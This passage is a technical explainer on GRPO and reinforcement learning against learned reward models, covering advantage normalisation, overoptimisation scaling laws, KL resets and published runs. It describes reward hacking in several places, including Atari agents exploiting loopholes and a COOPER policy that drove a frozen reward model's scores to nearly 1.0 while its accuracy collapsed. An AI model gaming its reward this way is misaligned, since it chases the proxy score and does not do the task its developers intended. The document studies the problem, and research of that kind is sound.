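| Spread of true quality | Correlation with score | Share of score variance due to error | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.96 | 8% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 26% | 83% |
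| 0.3 | 0.71 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 90% | 60% |

The reward model's errors are equally large in the top and bottom rows. GRPO always rescales the scores to the same spread, so error makes up whatever part of the advantages quality does not. Under the idealised update, true quality improves at a rate of 0.96 in the top row but only 0.03 in the bottom one, while the average error of the policy's answers rises at a rate of 0.09 in the top row and 0.28 in the bottom one.

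Success is one reason why true quality varies less later in training. If quality is simply right or wrong and the policy is right with probability $p$, the spread is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is 0.5 when half the answers are right and 0.1 when 99% are. (In the earlier example with normally distributed quality, optimisation left the spread unchanged, but quality there had no upper limit.)

The policy's answers also lose variety. *DAPO* (2025), a report on a large open-source training system, describes early runs with PPO or GRPO in which the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, fell quickly and the answers in some groups became nearly identical. The report attributes this partly to clipping, which can let common tokens take over by limiting how much rare ones can gain. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping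 takes effect, while a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise almost to 1.

If answers become nearly identical in wording, the reward model should make nearly the same error on each, and shared errors cancel. The correlation falls only when the answers' true qualities converge faster than the errors do. This could happen if every answer reaches the same correct result but the reward model responds to differences in their length or confidence of tone.

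A rule-based verifier avoids this problem because it gives equally correct answers exactly equal scores. When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the policy. If each answer is right with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems and found that 44% of groups of eight would have no effect. A learned reward model will hardly ever give two different texts exactly the same score, so those groups would still produce advantages of normal size. Clearer reasoning might account for some of the differences in score, and the reward model's errors for the rest.

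Advantages are zero when all the scores in a group are exactly tied, but they do not approach zero when the scores are only close together, as in the group with scores from 0.981 to 0.989. *COPO* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that advantages approach zero as the variance of a group's scores approaches zero. This is true only for exact ties, which are common with the rule-based rewards the paper uses.

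### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Without the division, small differences between scores slow training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study training that follows the gradient of the average score, with a KL penalty but without dividing by each group's standard deviation. If the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write, the gradient is close to zero. They prove a lower bound on the time needed for average reward, proxy or gold, to rise by a given amount. This bound scales as the variance of the scores to the power $-1/3$, so a thousandfold fall in variance makes it ten times higher.

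The policy can therefore improve arbitrarily slowly with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, and quickly with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but scores one good answer far above everything else. Razin and colleagues also prove that the best reward model depends on the policy, because the same reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's likely answers and nearly equal scores to another's. They prove these results for a simplified policy in which every possible answer has its own adjustable weight.

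The main experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and used a strong public reward model as the gold reward. It compared five reward models of varying accuracy with one that ranked every pair correctly. This perfectly accurate model was the gold reward with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half the prompts. Training on it raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect reward model even worked better than training on the gold reward directly, but in longer runs with imperfect models, the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

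After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of a reward model's scores and −0.28 with its on-policy accuracy. In further experiments with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the correlation with variance was only 0.26 to 0.41. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain better than either did alone.

These results carry over to GRPO only in part. The main experiments used REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which compares each answer with the mean of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does, so the factor of 0.001 would cancel, and the slow but perfectly accurate reward model would give the same advantages as the gold reward. GRPO avoids this slow learning by enlarging small differences between scores, but that also enlarges differences due to error. Razin and colleagues warn that multiplying scores can amplify noise in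 the estimated gradient, and in preliminary experiments they found that rescaling did not change the trends.

They also ran GRPO itself, with three policies and four public reward models. The table gives the rise in gold reward for each combination.

| Reward model | Policy: Pythia-1B | Policy: Llama-3.2-1B | Policy: Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.131 | 0.290 | 0.150 |
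| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.067 | 0.281 | 0.159 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.101 | 0.274 | 0.139 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.080 | 0.279 | 0.140 |

The best reward model for Pythia was not the best for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For Llama-3.2-1B, the differences between reward models were too small to separate from the variation between runs. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was the most accurate of the four reward models on a fixed collection of other models' answers, but it was never the best one to train against. RM-Gemma-2B was the least accurate on each policy's own answers. Training against it raised the proxy reward the most for all three policies, but it never raised the gold reward the most.

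A policy changes during training, so a reward model that suits it at the start may not suit it later. The experiments compared different starting policies but did not track this change within a run.

### Dropping the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, propose removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO. They call the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right", and its advantage is $r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)$. RLOO uses the same advantage, apart from a constant factor. They object that the division gives extra weight to questions the policy nearly always or almost never gets right, because the scores on those questions vary little.

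When nearly all of a group's answers are right or nearly all are wrong, the rare answer gets a larger advantage than it would in an evenly split group, but the group as a whole does not, because the mean square of the advantages is always 1. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the bias as larger advantages on very easy and very hard prompts, which is true only of the rare answer. Bay and Yearick show that with 0/1 scores, the factor that scales the update is the group's standard deviation under GRPO and the square of that under Dr. GRPO. For a group with one correct answer in eight, the factor is 0.33 under GRPO and 0.11 under Dr. GRPO, compared with 0.5 and 0.25 for an evenly split group. Both algorithms give the most weight to evenly split groups, but Dr. GRPO gives lopsided groups relatively less weight than GRPO does.

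With a learned reward model, Dr. GRPO keeps small score errors from producing large advantages. In the group with scores from 0.981 to 0.989, the largest advantage is 0.004, compared with 1.26 under GRPO. If true quality has a spread of 1.0 on half the prompts and 0.1 on the other half, and error has a spread of 0.3 on all of them, then under the idealised update true quality initially rises 2.7 times as fast as average error with GRPO and 5.6 times as fast with Dr. GRPO. The improvement comes entirely from giving less weight to groups in which error dominates, because the scores within each group are no more accurate.

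Dr. GRPO also loses two protections that the division gives GRPO. First, errors of scale no longer cancel, so a reward model that spreads its scores for poems ten times too widely gives poems ten times too much weight. Second, the advantage produced by a large error is no longer capped. If the reward model overrates one of eight otherwise equal answers by 100 points, that answer's advantage is 2.65 under GRPO but 87.5 under Dr. GRPO. Removing the division therefore helps against small errors in groups of closely matched answers, but makes the rare, extreme errors of a heavy-tailed reward model more dangerous. Both algorithms still pass on ranking errors in groups with widely spread scores.

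Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also be useful when the rewards are correct. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO improved the policy on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. The division gives lopsided groups extra weight, which helps if a group's one high score marks a real success but does harm if it marks an error.

Liu and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO only on mathematics with rule-based rewards of 0 or 1. It kept the policy's reasoning performance and made its wrong answers considerably shorter. Dr. GRPO stops dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, but it also stops dividing each answer's loss by its length. That division had weakened the penalty per token on long wrong answers. The comparison changed both at once, so it does not isolate the effect of removing the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues also dropped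 the KL penalty, for a reason that applies to a rule-based verifier but not to a frozen reward model.

### Discarding groups with no spread

*DAPO* keeps the division but discards every group whose answers are all correct or all incorrect, because those groups provide no training signal. It samples more prompts until the batch is full. Adding this method, called dynamic sampling, to a system that already had several other improvements raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42% to 50%.

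*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that the filter discards most groups for hard prompts instead of finding a signal in them, which biases training towards problems of medium difficulty. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that, with groups of eight, dynamic sampling raised the training objective but not accuracy on the task. Its explanation is that the filter may remove the correct answers to a prompt and leave the inferior ones. But DAPO as published removes whole groups, so the result may not apply to it.

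The filter would remove almost no groups scored by a learned reward model, because exact ties are rare. A developer could instead discard groups whose scores have a spread below some threshold, but the reward model's errors contribute to that spread. With an error spread of 0.3, the scores have an expected spread of about 0.30 when the answers are equally good and 0.32 when true quality has a spread of 0.1. These values are too close to tell apart in a group of eight. A useful threshold would have to be well above the error spread, which the developer would need to estimate from trusted labels. Even then, a group in which the reward model badly overrates one answer would have a wide spread and pass the filter. Dividing by the spread would also still enlarge small errors in any closely matched group that remained.

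The same difficulty affects methods that predict reward spread before sampling. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) trains a small network to predict how much the rewards for a question will vary, and favours questions with high predictions. With verifiable rewards, this matched ordinary GRPO in up to 78% fewer training steps. With a learned reward model, such a network would favour questions where the reward model's errors vary widely, as well as questions where the answers differ in quality.

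Han and colleagues keep the groups that DAPO discards and give every answer a second advantage besides the usual one, based on how far its prompt's mean reward lies above or below the batch mean. This second advantage has more influence when the answers to a prompt agree. Rule-based rewards have the same scale on every prompt, so the comparison between prompts is at least consistent. With a reward model trained on pairs, however, the constant $b$ would no longer cancel. If the reward model added 5 points to every answer about medicine, training would tend to reinforce all of those answers, including the bad ones.

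## How far can a policy be trained against a fixed reward model before true quality falls?

In most experiments that measured true quality, training against a fixed reward model raised it for a while and then lowered it, even as the reward model's scores kept rising. How far the policy can move before quality falls depends on the reward model's size and training data, and on the optimisation algorithm. The most careful measurements used PPO and best-of-n sampling, a simpler method, so they are better evidence for the general pattern than for when to stop a GRPO run.

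### Early evidence from games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using a reward predictor fitted to comparisons between one- to two-second video clips. They normally kept collecting comparisons while the agent learned, but in one variant they collected them only at the start. The predictor then captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part sometimes led to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same volley could go on for ever.

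Poor data might explain that failure, since an agent that has barely begun to learn gives few examples of good play. But frozen reward models also failed in some games when their data came from the whole of training. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze the reward models from their most successful runs, which had learned from 6,800 comparisons spread over training, and used them to train new agents from scratch on nine games. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a reward model that was still learning. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where they found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the game score collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only when the feedback had stopped.

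### A large model in place of human judges

Finding the point where true quality starts to fall takes far more human judgements than researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its scores to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs written by the policy. They kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against one frozen proxy at a time and measured the true reward with the gold model throughout.

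They optimised in two ways. The first was PPO, in most runs with no KL penalty. The second was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score becomes the output. This leaves the policy's weights alone but still changes the distribution of its answers, by a KL divergence of

$$D_{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 nats for $n = 60{,}000$.

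The pattern appears only in averages over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100 answers, the top one was a sentence about tornadoes, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top one was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55.

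### Two curves and their peaks

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy to the current one, and let $R(d)$ be the average gold score, with the starting policy's average set to zero. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit their results well:

$$R_{BoN}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{RL}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ governs how fast quality rises at first, and $b$ governs how fast overoptimisation cuts into the gain. Both depend on the optimisation method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying candidates rather than deriving them from theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably fails very close to that point.

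The gold score peaks where the slope is zero:

$$a - 2bd = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad\qquad a - b\log d - b = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d = e^{a/b-1}$$

Putting these distances back into the formulas gives peak scores of $a^2/(4b)$ for best-of-n and $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. (One caption in the paper gives $a/(2b)$ as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

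With invented coefficients of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$ for a reinforcement-learning run, the gold score peaks at 1.79, where $d = e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$, a KL divergence of about 20 nats. It falls to 1.11 at 80 nats, and at about 148 nats the policy is no better than when it started.

The peak is very sensitive to the coefficients because their ratio appears in an exponent. If $b$ were 0.35 instead of 0.4, the peak would move from 20 nats to 41, so a 12.5% error in $b$ would put the estimated stopping point off by a factor of two.

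Gao and colleagues link $a$ and $b$ to different kinds of error. They expect selecting overrated answers to affect mainly $a$, making the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. They attribute the fall in gold score, and so most of $b$, to answers unlike those used to fit the proxy.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models allowed more optimisation before true quality fell. In the reinforcement-learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same $a$ for every proxy size, while $b$ shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. Under the formula above, a smaller $b$ means that true quality peaks after more optimisation and at a higher value. In best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed with proxy size, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters.

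Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons used to train a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters. More data raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, but they found no simple formula for either coefficient. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons did not help, but using four times as many comparisons helped a great deal. They also found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, even if they differ in size and amount of training data.

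A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Two sizes are too few to establish that policy size generally has little effect on where the peak occurs.

### What a KL penalty changes

Gao and colleagues tested several strengths of a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With a stronger penalty, the policy stopped moving away sooner. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. In their experiments, the penalty therefore had the same effect on true quality as stopping the run early. They add that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

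Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the design with open models, using a policy of 1.4 billion parameters, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a gold model of 7 billion. In many of their experiments, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human judges. A KL penalty coefficient of 0.2 eliminated overoptimisation in their PPO runs but left the policy significantly worse than it could have been. With an ensemble of reward models, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough. This fits the comparison with early stopping, since a penalty strong enough to hold the policy short of the peak also gives up some of the gain, and choosing the right strength requires knowing where the peak is. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) describes the same problem in GRPO for image generators, where a heavy KL penalty can slow the improvement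 of true quality along with that of the proxy score.

Gao and colleagues also observed that PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to produce less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but they could not explain why. GRPO uses the same limit, called clipping, but any protection it gives is lost when each batch is used for only one update, as in the main *DeepSeekMath* run.

### Drift when the reference model is reset

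All of these measurements used the KL divergence from the starting policy. Shao and colleagues' iterative GRPO instead restarts the KL penalty from zero in each round. If a developer does this but keeps the reward model frozen, limiting the KL divergence in each round no longer limits the total divergence from the starting policy.

A simple Gaussian model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that one feature of the policy's answers is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, and that training shifts only its mean. A shift of $m$ produces a KL divergence of

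$$D_{KL} = \frac{m^2}{2s^2}$$

so a round that covers 5 nats shifts the mean by $\sqrt{10}\,s$, or about 3.16 standard deviations. Four such rounds in the same direction shift it by 12.65 standard deviations. The divergence from the original policy is then $160/2 = 80$ nats, not 20. In general, $k$ rounds of $K$ nats in one direction add up to $k^2K$ nats.

With a frozen reward model, the same features earn high scores in every round, so there is reason to expect each round to move the policy in a similar direction. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as it would if the policy moved steadily along one line. If the rounds moved the policy in unrelated directions, the total divergence would be only $kK$, and it could be smaller still if a later round reversed an earlier one.

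The next table applies the invented curve above, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, to rounds of 5 nats in one direction.

| Rounds completed | KL within the latest round | KL from the original policy | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 3 | 5 | 45 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 5 | 80 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 5 | 125 | 0.38 |

A developer who watched only the second column would see no change. Adding up the rounds would put the policy at 20 nats after the fourth round, exactly at the peak, but the policy is actually long past the peak by then.

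The same conclusion follows from the penalty itself. The best policy under a KL penalty, as in the earlier normal example, multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its score. If that policy becomes the next reference model and the scores stay the same, each further round multiplies by the same factor again. After $T$ rounds,

$$\pi_T(o \mid q) \;\propto\; \pi_0(o \mid q)\; e^{T r/\beta}$$

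*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) states that $T$ exact rounds with coefficient $\beta$ equal one round with coefficient $\beta/T$. Ten rounds with resets therefore weaken the penalty tenfold.

Even two rounds can be too many. In the earlier example of a rare, worthless answer that the reward model overrates, a KL coefficient of 0.1 limited that answer to 13% of the policy's output. Resetting the reference to the trained policy and running a second round at 0.1 raises it to 96%, the same as a single round at 0.05. The KL divergence is about 0.5 nats in the first round and 1.8 in the second, each measured from the policy at the start of that round, but the final policy is 6.4 nats from the original.

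Developers still have good reasons to reset the reference model. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out that a penalty tied permanently to the starting policy must be weak to allow much improvement, and a weak penalty doesn't stop the policy from losing good answers it could once produce. Its theory shows that with regular resets, and accurate enough optimisation in each round, the policy can still produce those answers while approaching the optimum. That is what a developer wants if the reward is sound, but a policy trained on a frozen proxy approaches the proxy's optimum, which may be a bad policy.

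Frequent resets can hide how far a policy has moved. *DeepSeek-R1* divides the R1-Zero run into 26 periods. A policy that moved only 0.1 nats in each period, always in the same direction, would end up about 68 nats from where it began.

Retraining the reward model at each reset would change the calculation. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if $d$ adds up across rounds and every new reward model has the same $a$ and $b$. After $k$ equal rounds covering a total distance $d$, the gold score would be

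$$R = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

In the example above, four rounds would then give a gold score of 6.07 instead of 1.11. They did not test this and expected it to fail for large $k$. The gain is probably smaller in practice, since *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) still found some overoptimisation after four rounds with retrained reward models.

### What later studies confirmed and revised

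Later studies also found that quality rises and then falls. Coste and colleagues reproduced the pattern with open models, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In the 2024 paper, the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the relation between distance and quality well, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold reward. But a quadratic in $d$, the form Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. Results near the peak may therefore not show which curve is right, and the two curves differ considerably at larger distances, where the logarithmic one falls more slowly.

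True quality does not always rise and then fall when a policy is optimised against an imperfect reward model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of methods that select among answers without retraining the policy. Depending on how the reward model's errors relate to the answers that optimisation favours, true quality may keep improving, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A developer therefore cannot assume that the gold score will eventually fall, or that it will rise before it does.

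Theory supports the idea that there is a best amount of optimisation against an imperfect proxy. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies a softer version of best-of-$n$ that favours high-scoring answers but doesn't always pick the top one. Stronger selection increases both the possible gain in true reward and the damage from the proxy's errors, so for each $n$ some selection strength balances the two.

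*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) makes the largest revision, which concerns the effect of data. It repeated the gold-model design on a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, it recorded the highest average gold score achieved with any amount of selection. This peak grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for linear growth. Growth with $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the experiment clearly shows that returns diminish quickly but barely distinguishes $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$.

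Aouad and colleagues also derive a limit on the improvement. In their model, the gold scores of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. No policy that learns from $M$ comparisons and stays within $K$ nats of the starting policy can then gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

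on average. Up to a point, a larger KL budget permits a larger gain. Beyond about $\log(pM)$ nats the data become the limit, and further optimisation can only add risk. A hundred times as many comparisons would justify only about 4.6 more nats.

Aouad and colleagues added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so their results don't separate the benefit of more labels from that of more varied prompts. They also only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, and they name policy training as future work.

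### Why a KL threshold does not carry over to a GRPO run

If the gold score peaks at 20 nats in a small PPO experiment, one obstacle to stopping a large GRPO run at the same figure is that the units differ. Gao and colleagues measured the divergence between distributions over whole answers, while GRPO averages its KL term over tokens. *SumRank* (2026), for example, defines the term at the token level. The divergence over a whole answer is roughly the average per token times the number of tokens, so a logged value of 0.02 corresponds to about 2 nats for answers of 100 tokens, 20 nats for answers of 1,000 and 200 nats for a chain of reasoning 10,000 tokens long.

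A policy can therefore get worse while its logged KL divergence stays small. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal-reasoning model trained with GRPO against a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45, the logged KL rose from 0.0009 to 0.007 and the proxy reward rose too, but accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The size of the drop is uncertain with so few questions, but a developer waiting for the logged KL to reach 20 would have missed it.

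Different algorithms use up KL divergence at very different rates, so converting the units would not be enough. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more of it than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise, and they advise against using it to compare algorithms. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, best-of-n with 12,500 samples reached 8.4 nats, while some PPO runs went past 150. Changes unrelated to the reward can add to a policy's divergence without affecting quality, and a small, well-aimed shift can change its behaviour greatly. GRPO's updates differ from PPO's, and no conversion rate between them is known.

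Copying the penalty coefficient is no safer. *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of DeepSeek's models, notes that GRPO keeps the penalty in the loss. Dividing by the group's standard deviation therefore rescales the scores but not the penalty. For a group with standard deviation $S$, a coefficient of $\beta$ acts like one of $\beta S$ on the original scores. If $S$ falls from 1.0 to 0.1, the penalty becomes ten times weaker relative to the same difference in score.

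The position of the peak also depends on the reward model. A large run will usually have a larger reward model trained on more comparisons, which should move the peak further out, but it may also have harder prompts and longer answers, which could move it either way. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at similar points, which is mild evidence that policy size matters little. However, Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may not hold for models capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, which theirs were not.

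The gold reward in these experiments also comes from a reward model. That model can share errors with the proxies, especially when both come from similar pretrained models and the proxies learn from its labels. An answer that exploits a shared error raises both scores, so people reading the answers might see quality fall before the gold score drops.

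## What happened when GRPO was run against a frozen reward model?

Published GRPO runs with a learned reward model include clear successes and at least one collapse. The successful runs either ended after a few hundred steps or only made the policy more likely to produce answers it could already generate. In the run that collapsed, the policy's performance improved for about 120 steps and then fell far below its starting point.

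### Runs that improved the policy

The first policy trained with GRPO, DeepSeekMath-RL 7B, became more accurate on four math benchmarks. Shao and colleagues trained it on about 144,000 English questions related to two of them, GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH (competition problems). Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also rose on two Chinese benchmarks outside the training data, from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH and from 73.2% to 79.6% on MGSM-zh. These are gains in gold reward because benchmark problems come with an answer key.

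Shao and colleagues call the reward model used in this run the "initial" one and do not state whether they updated it before they finished training the policy. The result shows that GRPO can improve a policy with a learned reward, but it is weaker evidence about a reward model that stays frozen for the whole run.

The policy also changed less than the scores suggest. Shao and colleagues drew several answers per question before and after reinforcement learning. Training raised the share of questions on which the most common answer was right, but not the share on which at least one answer was right. The policy had become more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, but no better at finding new ones. Such a policy probably gives a reward model fewer unfamiliar answers to score. The reward model may in turn limit how much the policy changes. Shao and colleagues suggest that unless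 the reward model generalises to unfamiliar questions and answers, reinforcement learning may only stabilise the policy's existing output.

In a comparison on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO with a learned reward also beat a simpler method that samples answers from the current policy and trains on those that a rule marks correct. However, the simpler method never discourages wrong answers, so the source of the reward may not explain all of the improvement.

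*DeepSeek-R1* describes GRPO with learned reward models on a far larger policy, with 671 billion parameters. The second reinforcement-learning stage lasted 1,700 steps. It used rule-based rewards for reasoning prompts, and added general prompts, with rewards from the helpfulness and safety models, only for the last 400 steps. DeepSeek-AI kept this part short because it had found that more steps with the preference reward "may lead to reward hacking". By comparison, R1-Zero trained on rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps.

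In the second stage, the policy's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, two benchmarks of user preference, while its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. But both preference benchmarks use language models as judges, and the helpfulness reward model was trained on a language model's verdicts, which DeepSeek-AI collected with ArenaHard's prompt format. A habit that one such judge rates highly may well be rated highly by another, so these benchmarks could miss an error that the reward model shares with their judges.

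For this reward model's data set, DeepSeek-AI asked for four verdicts on each pair of answers, presented the two answers in random order, and kept only pairs with a clear margin. It also matched the lengths of winning and losing answers across the set so that the reward model would not simply learn to prefer long ones. Despite these precautions, it limited training against the reward model to 400 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that a reward from a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on, and that scaling up reinforcement learning on tasks such as writing remains an open problem.

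The move away from learned rewards in mathematics began among the people who had introduced GRPO. *DeepSeek-R1* credits Junxiao Song with both proposing the algorithm and introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) treats *DeepSeekMath* and *DeepSeek-R1* as stages of one research idea, with two abandoned branches along the way.

When Razin and colleagues ran GRPO briefly on small policies, the gold reward also rose for all twelve combinations of a policy and a fixed public reward model. These runs were too short to show what would happen if training continued.

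### A policy that improved and then collapsed

In *COOPER*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained policies with GRPO on three kinds of reward: a frozen reward model, the same reward model updated at every step, and a rule-based verifier called Math-Verify. They named the version with updates Cooper.

Hong and colleagues used a reward model called VerifyRM, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Unlike ordinary reward models, it reads the correct answer alongside the question and the policy's answer, then estimates the probability that the policy is right. They trained it on 58,700 answers by 11 language models, keeping only answers on which Math-Verify and a language-model judge agreed. On the mathematics part of the VerifyBench test set, VerifyRM was right about 89.4% of the answers, while five ordinary reward models were right about between 47% and 53%.

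The policies were Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Each was trained for ten passes over 10,000 problems from the DeepMath data set, with 16 answers per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.001. The table shows per cent accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with the average in the last column.

| Policy | Reward | GSM8K | SVAMP | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Math Odyssey | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
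| Qwen | before training | 74.1 | 84.6 | 54.6 | 20.2 | 39.3 | 54.6 |
| Qwen | rule | 76.4 | 87.3 | 57.6 | 23.3 | 42.8 | 57.5 |
| Qwen | frozen model | 30.8 | 72.0 | 29.7 | 1.4 | 11.9 | 29.2 |
| Qwen | updated model | 77.0 | 87.7 | 58.1 | 23.2 | 44.2 | 58.0 |
| Llama | before training | 50.4 | 71.3 | 29.6 | 6.4 | 34.8 | 38.5 |
| Llama | rule | 56.6 | 72.2 | 34.2 | 8.0 | 40.0 | 42.2 |
| Llama | frozen model | 36.3 | 59.4 | 20.7 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 24.8 |
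| Llama | updated model | 57.1 | 73.5 | 34.9 | 8.0 | 40.0 | 42.7 |

For Qwen with the frozen reward model, Hong and colleagues report an average of 38.91, which doesn't match the five scores they list. They describe the drop from the starting policy as 16% in relative terms, but their reported averages differ by 16 percentage points. Based on the five scores, the policy lost 25 points, nearly half its original accuracy. Even the reported average is well below the starting policy's, and Llama's averages, which do match its scores, show a drop of 14 points.

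With the frozen reward model, Qwen's accuracy on MATH500 rose to 58% by about step 120, close to the final accuracy of the version with updates. It then dropped below 52%, and the table's final figure of 29.7% suggests that it kept falling. If the batch size of 512 counts prompts, step 120 came after about six passes over the problems, so a developer who had planned five passes would have finished before the collapse and reported a success.

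As accuracy fell, the average training reward jumped to nearly 1.0, which means the reward model scored almost every answer as correct. In the run with updates, which produced a much better policy, the average reward stayed around 0.5. Hong and colleagues infer from the timing that the policy had learned to exploit the frozen model. The reward model was evidently still exploitable even though it had access to the correct answer.

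GRPO had little to slow the policy down at that point, since scores bunched near 1.0 still give advantages of normal size. The KL penalty was also weak. Its coefficient was low, and the algorithm published by Hong and colleagues copies the policy into the reference model at the start of every step. If the frozen run followed the same procedure, the penalty only measured how far the policy had moved within a single step.

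### New weights or new information?

Updating VerifyRM prevented the collapse, but it also gave VerifyRM labels that the frozen version never received. After each step, Hong and colleagues picked one of the policy's answers to each question that Math-Verify had marked correct. A copy of the policy from before training rewrote that answer to reach a wrong result. They then trained VerifyRM on the pair with the Bradley–Terry loss, skipping any question that yielded no valid pair.

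They chose Math-Verify for this job because the answers it accepts are nearly always correct. They tested it on 1,098 answers, 549 of them correct. It accepted 360, of which 345 were correct, so its precision was 96%. Its recall was only 63%, mostly because it cannot parse answers in unusual formats. A language-model judge, Qwen3-4B, accepted 543 of the 549 correct answers, but its precision was only 90%.

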